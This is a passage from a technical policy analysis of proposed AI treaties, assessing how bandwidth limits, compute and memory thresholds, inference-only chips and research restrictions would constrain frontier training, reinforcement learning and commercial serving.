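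The same arithmetic applies to the Covenant run itself. Each site sent about 2 GB per round and received up to 38 GB. At 1 MB per second, the download would take over ten hours, after only 20 minutes of computing, so the run would have been more than 30 times slower. (Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds at up to 110 megabits per second for uploads. Sending 2 GB at that speed would take more than twice as long, so the real links were probably faster.)

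Nobody has shown that the favourable combination in the table works. Lidin and colleagues compressed heavily but exchanged updates every 30 steps, and they say the longer interval in INTELLECT-1 made the model worse. Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged updates every 500 steps, but with an 8-billion-parameter model and only two groups. Compression on this scale also has to discard information. The lossless method in *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduced communication time by a factor of at most 1.35. The margin depends on how much information a developer can discard from the updates of a 671-billion-parameter model while exchanging them rarely, which is an open question.

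The traffic within one copy of a model is much harder to compress. *TACO* (2026) reports that developers can reduce gradients to about 4 bits per number, but that no earlier scheme kept training stable while compressing the data that chips exchange when they split the work of a single layer. The paper proposes a scheme that does. If this compression remains difficult, a copy of the model will have to fit largely within one pod, and the memory allowed in a pod will become a second limit on training.

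Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* relies on that second limit. Lucid, which designs verification systems, proposes pods of 72 chips, a much looser limit of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, and a router that sends each request to a random pod. It considers a violator training a model ten times the size of current frontier models, which it estimates have 6 trillion parameters. One training copy would need the memory of at least 36 pods, so the pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and Lucid estimates that training would be at least 350 times slower. That estimate deserves little weight because an AI research tool produced the analysis and Lucid has not yet built or tested the system.

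Lucid's approach works only for models too large for a pod. DeepSeek-R1 needs 6.7 TB of memory for training, so it fits in the rack that Lucid uses as its pod, which has 13.5 TB. At 125 MB per second, exchanging the uncompressed update for such a model would take three hours, about twice the 83 minutes of computing. Compression would remove the delay. Lucid says its design does not address training at or below the current frontier size, but a treaty with a threshold as low as MIRI's would have to address it.

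A drafter could restore some of the margin by lowering the limit. At Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit of 125 KB per second, every figure in the table would be eight times higher, and a violator's best case would become 29-fold. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy 72-chip pod's serving traffic is 1.4 MB per second, already above their own proposed ceiling, so the lower limit would slow lawful work to less than a tenth of its speed. This leaves little room between the bandwidth that serving needs and the bandwidth that training could use.

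A treaty that wrote 1 MB per second into its text would therefore probably need amending. Developers adapt to slow links, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on export-compliant chips, and researchers have already found several ways to cut the data exchanged during training by a hundredfold or more. It would be safer to let a technical body set the figure, as the MIRI draft does, and to require that body to test it regularly against the best published training methods.

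### Many small sites on ordinary internet connections

Undeclared sites pose a different problem because nobody limits their network connections. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how far a developer could get using sites that each stay below the MIRI draft's original threshold, the computing capacity of 16 H100s. He assumed 100-megabit-per-second internet connections, slower than the average American home's download speed, and a training time of up to 740 days.

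The simulator multiplies the total computing that the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η, to account for the losses from splitting up the run. In its full form, η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act. The loss from steps that sites take alone (η_H) is 2 to 10 percent. The loss from compression (η_comp) is about 1 percent, based on the Covenant run. The loss from disagreement between many copies of the model (η_rep) is usually the largest, at 10 to 85 percent. The last term, η_act, applies only when several sites share one copy and have to send each other compressed intermediate results.

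A further factor, χ, covers quality. Small sites have little memory and can hold only a small model, which then receives far more training than is efficient for its size. The quality-adjusted figure is the amount of well-organised computing in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model. Rahman's results, with the cheapest arrangement for each target, were:

| Target | Training computation (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency (η) | Quality-adjusted (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
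|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the MIRI draft | 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 60% | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| Testing duties in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | 42% | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
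| Reporting duties in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

In the last two rows, pairs of sites share each copy of the model, which raises the efficiency but takes many more sites.

The results are worst for the MIRI draft, the strictest treaty. A developer could exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP in two years with two hidden sites and $1.6 million of chips. Low-communication training contributes little to this, since a single site of 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would come close to the limit in the same time. It matters more for runs of 10^25 FLOP, which would take one such site about 20 years.

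Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and can produce models as capable as the current frontier. His figures only partly support this. The largest run he reports is 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's proposal would ban training. After the adjustment for quality, it is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's run and less than a twentieth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for modest overtraining, which developers often choose because it makes models cheaper to run. But the overtraining here isn't modest, since the model receives 51 times as much training as is efficient for its size.

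The simulator also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, which supply its main efficiency terms, to scenarios with up to 300 times as many parameters and 250 times as many copies. With more conservative assumptions about compressing intermediate results, the quality-adjusted size of a run on 2,000 sites falls by about half. Rahman assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text. He considers the finding that distributed runs can cross the thresholds robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The table's rows for smaller runs are therefore the most credible, particularly the second, whose run is only seven times larger than the Covenant run.

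The 740-day limit on a run's length depends on the treaty, because a developer gains nothing by continuing a run that a later one, with better chips, algorithms and funding, would overtake. Rahman calculates the limit as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), using the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates, hardware efficiency grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency 3-fold and investment 3.5-fold, which makes T about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, T would be about two years. A ban on research would therefore deny violators better algorithms but make long, slow runs on hidden hardware more worthwhile.

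Costs rise sharply once bandwidth is scarce. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman estimates hardware costs of $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Ten megabits per second is 1.25 MB per second, close to the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, and hardware for the run costs 90 times as much at that speed as at 100 megabits. This is separate evidence that a limit of about 1 MB per second hinders training even with compression as strong as Covenant's, though only for small sites.

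Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps as a defence against hidden sites. A developer who has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on chips can easily pay for a fast connection, and a government could not slow the whole country's broadband to stop it. He also doubts that inspectors could recognise a training run from internet traffic, because providers cannot read encrypted data and its volume would be unremarkable. The July experiment is consistent with this because it applied limits inside a declared data centre, where inspectors can see the cables.

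For undeclared sites, Rahman recommends a chip registry, whistleblower rewards, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Each extra site requires more purchases and more staff, any of whom could report it. He rates the inspections, and the registry if chips can also prove their location, as moderately effective against states, and whistleblower programmes as weak. He thinks no single measure would stop a determined government.

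### The memory criterion

Rahman's work has changed the MIRI draft. The original version covered a cluster of chips only if its computing capacity exceeded that of 16 H100s. Its rule on chips networked for a single job forbade distributed training, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which drew on Rahman's simulations, added the draft's second test, the threshold of 1,280 GB of memory.

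The change matters because chips differ in their ratio of memory to speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips compute slightly more slowly than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. Under the original definition, an owner could have kept them unregistered and used them to train a model of about 240 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that the largest model trainable with 1,280 GB has about 91 billion parameters. (He allows about 14 bytes per parameter, while the earlier figure of 128 billion assumed ten.) The developer must then either overtrain a small model or divide a larger one between sites and lose efficiency because the links are slow.

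Four of the seven arrangements in Rahman's table use sites with more than 1,280 GB, which the amended draft would require to register. An evader could still use smaller sites at a higher cost. According to the April post, the new test nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's May paper gives the same increase in sites but estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost only about 50 percent more, or roughly $46 million instead of $31 million. An extra $15 million is not much for a government, so the test helps mainly by requiring more sites, each of which gives inspectors and informants another chance to discover the run.

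The size of that benefit depends on the run. The April post says that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that nobody could guarantee that every technician who visited them would stay silent. The largest arrangement in the May paper has 4,706 sites, and the one that breaks MIRI's own ban has two. Each of those two sites contains 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the memory criterion doesn't cover them.

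The criterion will also catch more equipment as chips improve. Rahman says it would place little burden on others, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB. But the chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack have 192 GB each, so seven of them exceed the threshold. A laboratory that replaced an eight-H100 server with one containing eight of these newer chips would go from half the threshold to 20 percent above it, and would have to register.

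## Whether limiting training still limits what AI can do

Even if the limits worked and nobody managed a large training run in secret, AI would still improve if developers had other ways to make it more capable. Scher and colleagues based their 2025 draft on the observation that recent advances came mainly from putting more computation into training. But they already saw early signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer.

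### How much still comes from pretraining

Late in 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly models predict the next token of a text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration in the graph over the past year or so, which suggests that pretraining is far from exhausted. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

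Better algorithms would loosen a cap on computation but not a perplexity limit, because a perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining. But Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among its weaknesses, and Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it. In their example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, though it would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They would use perplexity limits only alongside other measures.

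*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave small models a fixed budget of computation and varied the split between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, the best models used almost all of it for pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak start. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. For larger models, extra RL did little. The number of problems a model solved in at least one of 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly as RL continued, while using the same computation for pretraining could raise it.

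These results only partly support the treaty drafters. RL cannot replace pretraining, but the treaties would let states keep models that have already been through expensive pretraining, so a developer could start RL from a strong position. The experiments are also far from practice, since DeepSeek-R1 has more than 30,000 times as many parameters as the 20-million-parameter model. Frontier developers seldom publish the share of computation they use for RL.

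### What reinforcement learning needs from hardware

Developers can split reinforcement learning between two groups of chips. One group runs many copies of the current model to generate attempts at tasks. Once the attempts have scores, the other group runs them through the model again, computes gradients, updates the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and sends the new parameters to the first group for the next round.

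Generating the attempts that a model trains on is inference, and it usually takes most of the time because the chips produce text one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching data from memory. However, generating a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes about six, so a developer who trained once on every attempt would spend three-quarters of the operations on training. An inspector watching the chips would therefore see mainly inference, even though training would account for most of the operations counted toward a FLOP limit.

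The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so at eight operations per parameter, each token takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. The limit would then allow about 340 billion tokens, or 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A developer who stayed under 10^22 FLOP could make 3.4 million attempts without asking permission.

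Interconnect limits do even less to restrict RL. A 72-chip rack has enough memory to train DeepSeek-R1, so it could do the RL itself and send almost nothing to other pods. If each chip equals 2.25 H100s and runs at half speed, the rack would reach 10^23 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about five months. RL would take longer, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. So slow links between pods would not enforce either of MIRI's limits on training, and inspectors would have to check what happens inside the pod.

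A developer could also have other pods generate attempts. These pods would send back only text, which uses as little bandwidth as ordinary serving, but they would need the new parameters after each update. Sending all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters at two bytes each would take 15 days at 1 MB per second. With LoRA, the developer would send only the adapter. If the adapter had 0.8 percent as many numbers as the model, as in the earlier matrix example, it would be about 10 GB and take three hours to send. The other pods could keep generating with the previous adapter during the transfer.

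Adapters also reduce the memory that training needs. DeepSeek-R1 is too large to train in full on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. With an adapter, the model's fixed parameters would take up 671 GB and the adapter and its training statistics about 52 GB, leaving more than 500 GB for the training computation. The MIRI draft would count this as training but would not have inspectors monitor a cluster this small. It is uncertain how much an adapter can add to a model's abilities, as opposed to changing its behaviour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to investigate whether LoRA could work even for pretraining.

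Inference-only chips would leave a similar gap. They could generate the attempts quickly and cheaply while a small group of training-capable chips made the updates. A chip that ran only signed models and adapters would close the gap, because it would reject each new version of the model. Restricting arithmetic or memory would not close it.

Inspectors could apply a similar test to ordinary chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes checking that monitored chips run only permitted models, for example by recomputing a sample of their work. RL would fail this check because it keeps changing the model. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

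### Experiments and better use of existing models

Companies also use chips for research, and there is little public evidence on how they divide their chips among final training runs, experiments and serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, citing a 2025 analysis by Denain and Wu, write that a significant amount of chip use is experimentation, which may look unlike either production training or serving. A limit that stopped only the largest runs would leave much of that work unaffected. One option from the AI Futures Project, a pause in which companies use all their computing capacity for inference, avoids this problem by counting only inference for outside customers. This would rule out experiments, RL and automated research inside the company.

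Taking away a large share of a developer's computing capacity may also slow it less than one would expect. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computation used. At Rahman's growth rates for recent years, hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment together raise the effective size of training runs about 14-fold a year. At that pace, halving a developer's chips would set it back about three months, and a 500-fold cut would set it back about two years and four months.

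No hardware limit prevents people from making better use of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. If longer reasoning could make up for a 100-fold difference in training, as *Beyond Training* suggests it might, then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would in effect be only a factor of five behind the largest runs of 2025. The extra reasoning would require more computation on every problem. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI notes that if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a lot of computing capacity, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

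The table sums up how each kind of limit would affect these sources of progress.

| | Monitored clusters with FLOP limits | Interconnect limit alone | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a larger model | ban at declared sites | severe slowdown | impractical |
| RL on an existing model | legal up to 10^23 FLOP | little effect inside a pod | can generate attempts, but updates need other chips |
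| Adapters | count as training, but hard to detect on small clusters | little effect | depends on whether the chip accepts unsigned adapters |
| Small experiments | need a separate research ban | little effect | need other chips |
| Longer reasoning and tools | no effect | no effect | may become cheaper |

### How long a cap lasts

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training limits AI less as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the cap could match a run G times larger after ln G / ln r years. The MIRI draft's cap is 10^24 FLOP, so G is 500 for a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many years it would be before each kind of run could match that frontier run. The last two columns assume that the chips work at half their 16-bit speed for a year.

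| Yearly gain in efficiency | Legal run of 10^24 FLOP | Legal run of 10^25 FLOP | 16 unmonitored H100s | 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15.3 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of historical trends by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI uses throughout its proposal. It is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The 60-fold rate is the top of Barnett's range of published estimates, and the sixfold and 16-fold rates illustrate the middle. Rahman assumed the 1.5-fold rate for a world in which a treaty had slowed research.

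Part of the twentyfold disagreement about the yearly rate of progress probably reflects differences in what researchers measure. Followers can catch up faster than leaders can advance. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, such as by copying proven efficiency gains or training on a rival's outputs. Under a treaty, developers could still learn from existing models, so high rates are plausible until a capped training run matches those models. After that, developers would have no leader to copy, and progress would probably slow.

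The size of the gap is also uncertain. Fithian's estimate for Astra in Nautilus implies a run of 5 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips were H100s running at half speed, and a larger run if the chips were newer. A frontier run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would extend the threefold case from 5.7 to 6.9 years.

When the gap closes, a legal run can produce a model as good as the ones states already have. If today's frontier models are tolerable, the cap therefore stays useful for longer than the table shows. For example, if danger began at ten times the computation of a frontier run, the cap would last another two years at the threefold rate. The cap does little about the immediate problem if today's models are already dangerous.

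The limit on further training of older models would weaken in the same way. If RL made up 5 to 32 percent of a frontier run, as in the 20-million-parameter experiments, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to match that RL after five to seven years at the threefold rate. But the range comes from very small models, so it is only illustrative.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold for the ten years that Holliday suggests for the hardwired pause only if efficiency improved less than 1.9-fold a year. His plan relies on scarce chips instead of a 10^24 cap, but efficiency gains would weaken it in the same way. At the threefold rate, ten years of progress would cut the hardware for an Astra-sized run from 100,000 chips to about two. If governments could reliably find only facilities of 10,000 chips or more, such a run would stay detectable for the whole decade only if efficiency improved by less than 26 percent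 a year. For a run ten times as large as Astra's, the limit is 58 percent.

Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge in Mint that the length of a pause depends on such gains. A pause would slow them, but it could last a decade only if progress fell far below its recent pace, which is unlikely unless governments restrict research as well as hardware.

### Whether research restrictions can work

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that if only computation or only algorithms were limited, AI could still become more capable through the other. They say that without research restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to keep the ban narrow.

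In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from June 2026, Aaron Scher asks how governments could check a ban on such research. This is difficult because research needs little hardware. He cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers made about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run about 250 experiments of that size in a year. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

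However, practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large runs. A secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. Scher says nobody has publicly established how far a chip shortage holds back frontier research.

He also expects the law to deter researchers. He puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 percent would reduce yearly gains from threefold to 12 percent, and the 500-fold gap would last 57 years. But a tenth of the researchers would probably achieve more than a tenth of the progress, because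 they would drop the least promising work first. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the gap would last 18 years. AI systems that could do the research themselves would shorten either period.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, not all of which strictly verify compliance. Eight target covert projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five target declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem to him the best ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request such inspections, which the inspected state cannot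 refuse, but no state has ever requested one.

Scher favours automated checks at declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only that it found a banned method, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. The system would have to resist manipulation, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the code. He also recommends reviewing every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but could not use that algorithm on the large clusters.

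Scher warns that governments could abuse these powers for political repression, to suppress legitimate research, or for excessive surveillance. He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. He identifies secret data centres as the hardest problem, since they could run both experiments and AI systems that propose ideas and write the code to test them. Once AI systems can do most research, a violator would need only chips, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal much less.

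### When inference itself would need monitoring

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett worries that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He describes 15 ways this could happen, from smuggled chips to lobbying by AI companies. He considers some reversible, such as states' refusal to accept international verification. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches such as longer reasoning, and the development, public release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

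Barnett defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Once such a model existed, limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to look for prohibited uses, such as biological weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models. They would need to cover small clusters as well as large ones, because Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

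A state could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy of the model, so deletion would not solve the problem. Ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about 1 TB. Barnett therefore thinks that governments should act before anyone trains such a model, even though nobody can predict which run will produce it.

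His plan permits inference on existing systems because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous, but that judgement may not last. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, some existing models may already meet the AI research part of Barnett's definition. An agreement would then have to monitor inference from its first day.

In the meantime, Barnett recommends steps he considers cheap: fitting new chips with location tracking that owners cannot switch off, steering small buyers towards cloud services instead of selling them chips, and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

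## Whether commercial serving fits inside the limits

The treaty proposals would let people keep using AI services while training stops. This would not work if companies need the same large, fast networks to serve a model as to train it. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by engineers at the German company Aleph Alpha, gives some grounds for this worry, stating that a provider needs several servers to host a large mixture-of-experts model effectively.

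Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy 72-chip pod needs only 1.4 MB per second, counting just the text of prompts and answers. Serving also involves four other kinds of traffic, and a limit on traffic between pods would affect only some of them.

### What moves when a model answers

The chips that share one copy of a model exchange the most data. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to nine experts at every layer. Zhao and colleagues count about 7,000 numbers per token, with one byte per number on the way to an expert and two on the way back. That comes to 189 KB per token at each layer, or about 11.5 MB over the model's 61 layers.

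In disaggregated serving, the chips that process the prompt must send its KV cache to the chips that generate the answer. Operators also save KV caches on shared disks so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation when the user sends another message. They also have to load the model onto the chips.

| Traffic | Size for DeepSeek-V3 | When it crosses a pod's boundary |
|---|---|---|
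| Text of prompts and answers | 2 bytes per token | always |
| Between the chips of one copy | about 11.5 MB per token | only if the copy spans several pods |
| KV cache, from prompt chips to answer chips | 70 KB per prompt token | if the two groups are in different pods |
| KV cache, to and from shared disks | 70 KB per token saved or reread | if pods share the disks |
| Loading the model | 671 GB per load | always, but rarely |

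Each copy of a model has to fit in one pod, because if it were split across pods, a link of 1 MB per second would carry the internal traffic for only one token every 11 or 12 seconds. An operator could load the model once, during a permitted burst, and keep the weights on disks inside the pod. That leaves the two kinds of KV cache traffic, which cross the pod boundary only if the operator arranges its chips that way.

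### How operators serve large models now

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving system in 2025. The system reads prompts on groups of 32 chips spread across four servers and writes answers on groups of 144 chips spread across 18, with ordinary network cards connecting the servers. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a vendor's summary, each eight-chip server read 73,700 tokens per second, including cached tokens, or wrote 14,800. Analytics Vidhya reports that the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion in 24 hours. At those speeds, that traffic would need about 96 servers to read the prompts and 131 to write the answers, or roughly 1,800 chips in total.

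DeepSeek's service would therefore have fitted easily under the ceiling of 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path*. A larger company would have to divide its chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) describes a deal that gives Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, mainly to serve Claude's subscribers. If each counted as one H100, Anthropic would have to split them into 22 clusters. Copies of a model work independently, so the split should barely reduce performance. But SpaceX originally used those chips for training, so an operator would have to disconnect or slow much of the existing network to comply with an interconnect limit.

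Racks with 72 chips are faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each chip in such a rack read 26,156 tokens per second or wrote 13,386 when running DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models with 2,000-token prompts. These speeds were 3.8 and 4.8 times what the team had achieved on H100s.

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested the larger V4 Pro and found that 72-chip racks did up to five times better than eight-chip servers in some settings. They explain that a rack's fast links can carry all the traffic between experts, while smaller servers have to send some of it over a slower network. The racks also split the two phases of serving, so the fivefold gain doesn't isolate the effect of using larger groups of chips. The improved settings in May spread the experts over only 16 chips.

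Operators can also serve these models on much smaller groups of chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 running on H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia made for China, with 8 chips reading prompts and 16 writing answers. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that one eight-chip H20 server produced 271 tokens per second for a single request to V4 Pro. It also reports a system that read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds. The largest open models therefore don't need a large network, although larger groups serve them more cheaply.

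### Different machines for prompts and answers

The different machines that chip companies paired in 2026 for the two phases need links between them. Nvidia describes three ways to combine its Vera Rubin racks of 72 GPUs with racks of Groq 3 LPX chips, and they differ greatly in what passes between the racks:

- The GPUs read the prompt and send its KV cache to the LPX rack once per turn, and the LPX rack writes the whole answer.
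- The GPUs keep the KV cache and compute attention, the part of each layer that looks back at earlier tokens, while the LPX rack does the rest of the layer. The racks exchange intermediate results once per full-attention layer, for every token. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, this would be about 0.9 MB per token in each direction.
- The LPX rack runs a small model that drafts tokens, and the GPUs run the large model that checks them. Each rack keeps its own KV cache, and only the draft tokens and corrections pass between them.

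Of the three, only drafting fits a tight limit between pods. It would still slow down if a treaty also restricted latency, as the MIRI draft allows, because the racks have to wait for each other.

Few performance measurements are available. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded a median of 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX system running Gemma 4 with a 100,000-token prompt, but that model has only 31 billion parameters. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that Nvidia's result came from a private system before release, while its competitors' figures came from live services. Nvidia gives only a projection for a 2-trillion-parameter model on the paired racks.

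Even less evidence is available about AMD's partnership with Cerebras, announced in July. The companies claim their combined system will produce five times as many tokens per watt as Cerebras chips alone, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*. They have not explained how they will connect the machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Cerebras partner on low latency high throughput AI inference*, so outsiders cannot calculate how an interconnect limit would affect the system.

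Cerebras's machines also show why a treaty should not define a pod as one rack. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company's new CS-4 rack holds 132 GB. It would take at least seven of these racks, working together, to hold V4 Pro, even with its weights stored at 4 bits each.

### How much KV cache would cross between pods

DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers for each token at each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues give.

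Suppose the 72-chip pod in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate only read prompts, at 720,000 tokens per second, and sent every KV cache to another pod. It would send about 50 GB per second. Their estimate for training traffic is 134 GB per second in each direction, less than three times as much. At the speed LMSYS measured on 72-chip racks, the pod would read 1.9 million tokens per second and send 132 GB per second of KV cache, about the same as the training estimate. An inspector who looked only at the volume of data leaving such a pod could not tell whether it was serving or training.

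DeepSeek's actual traffic was lower because its chips were slower. At 73,700 tokens per second, each server that read prompts would send about 5 GB per second, still more than 5,000 times the 1 MB per second limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

Newer models reduce this traffic. In a hybrid model, most layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every earlier token, so the KV cache grows much more slowly with prompt length. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured this in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). The table shows how fast a server with eight H200s produced KV cache when it read 32,000-token prompts.

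| Model | Parameters | Design | KV cache produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | full attention in every layer | 7.5 GB per second |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | full attention in every layer | 4.2 GB per second |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | hybrid | 1.0 GB per second |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | hybrid | 0.6 GB per second |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | hybrid | 0.3 GB per second |

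Even Ring-2.5-1T exceeds a limit of 1 MB per second by a factor of about 300. Still, the reduction was enough for the researchers to propose splitting the phases between data centres. They modelled a service in which 32 H200s at one site read only prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens, while 64 H20s at another handled everything else. The H200s would send an average of 1.6 GB per second over an ordinary Ethernet link. The researchers calculated that this service would have 54 percent more throughput than 96 H20s, but only about 15 percent more at equal cost. They calculated these gains from measured speeds and did not report running the whole service, so the 15 percent is a rough estimate of what an operator would lose by giving up the arrangement.

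A treaty that permitted links this fast would do little to limit low-communication training. At 1.6 GB per second, two pods could exchange an uncompressed update for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size in 14 minutes. If they trained for 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, they would have 83 minutes to complete each one.

### Shared disks

The second kind of KV cache traffic matters most for agents, which work through long tasks in many short turns. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by DeepSeek researchers, studied coding agents that took an average of 157 turns per task. The average turn had 32,700 tokens of context, of which only 429 were new. The model had already processed the other 98.7 percent, so the servers could read the KV cache for those tokens from disk. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token, that would mean reading 2.3 GB each turn. The paper found that the servers'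 connections to storage were the bottleneck in this kind of work.

Without saved caches, the chips would have to process the whole context at every turn, which for these agents means processing 76 times as many input tokens. In DeepSeek's service as a whole, 56.3 percent of input tokens came from saved caches in 2025, so without them its chips would have had to process about 2.3 times as many.

Operators can comply with a limit and still use saved caches by putting disks inside each pod and sending every message in a conversation to the same pod. This would still lose some efficiency, because each pod would need its own copy of text that many users share, such as an application's standing instructions, and a busy pod could not easily pass a conversation to an idle one. No published test has measured this loss.

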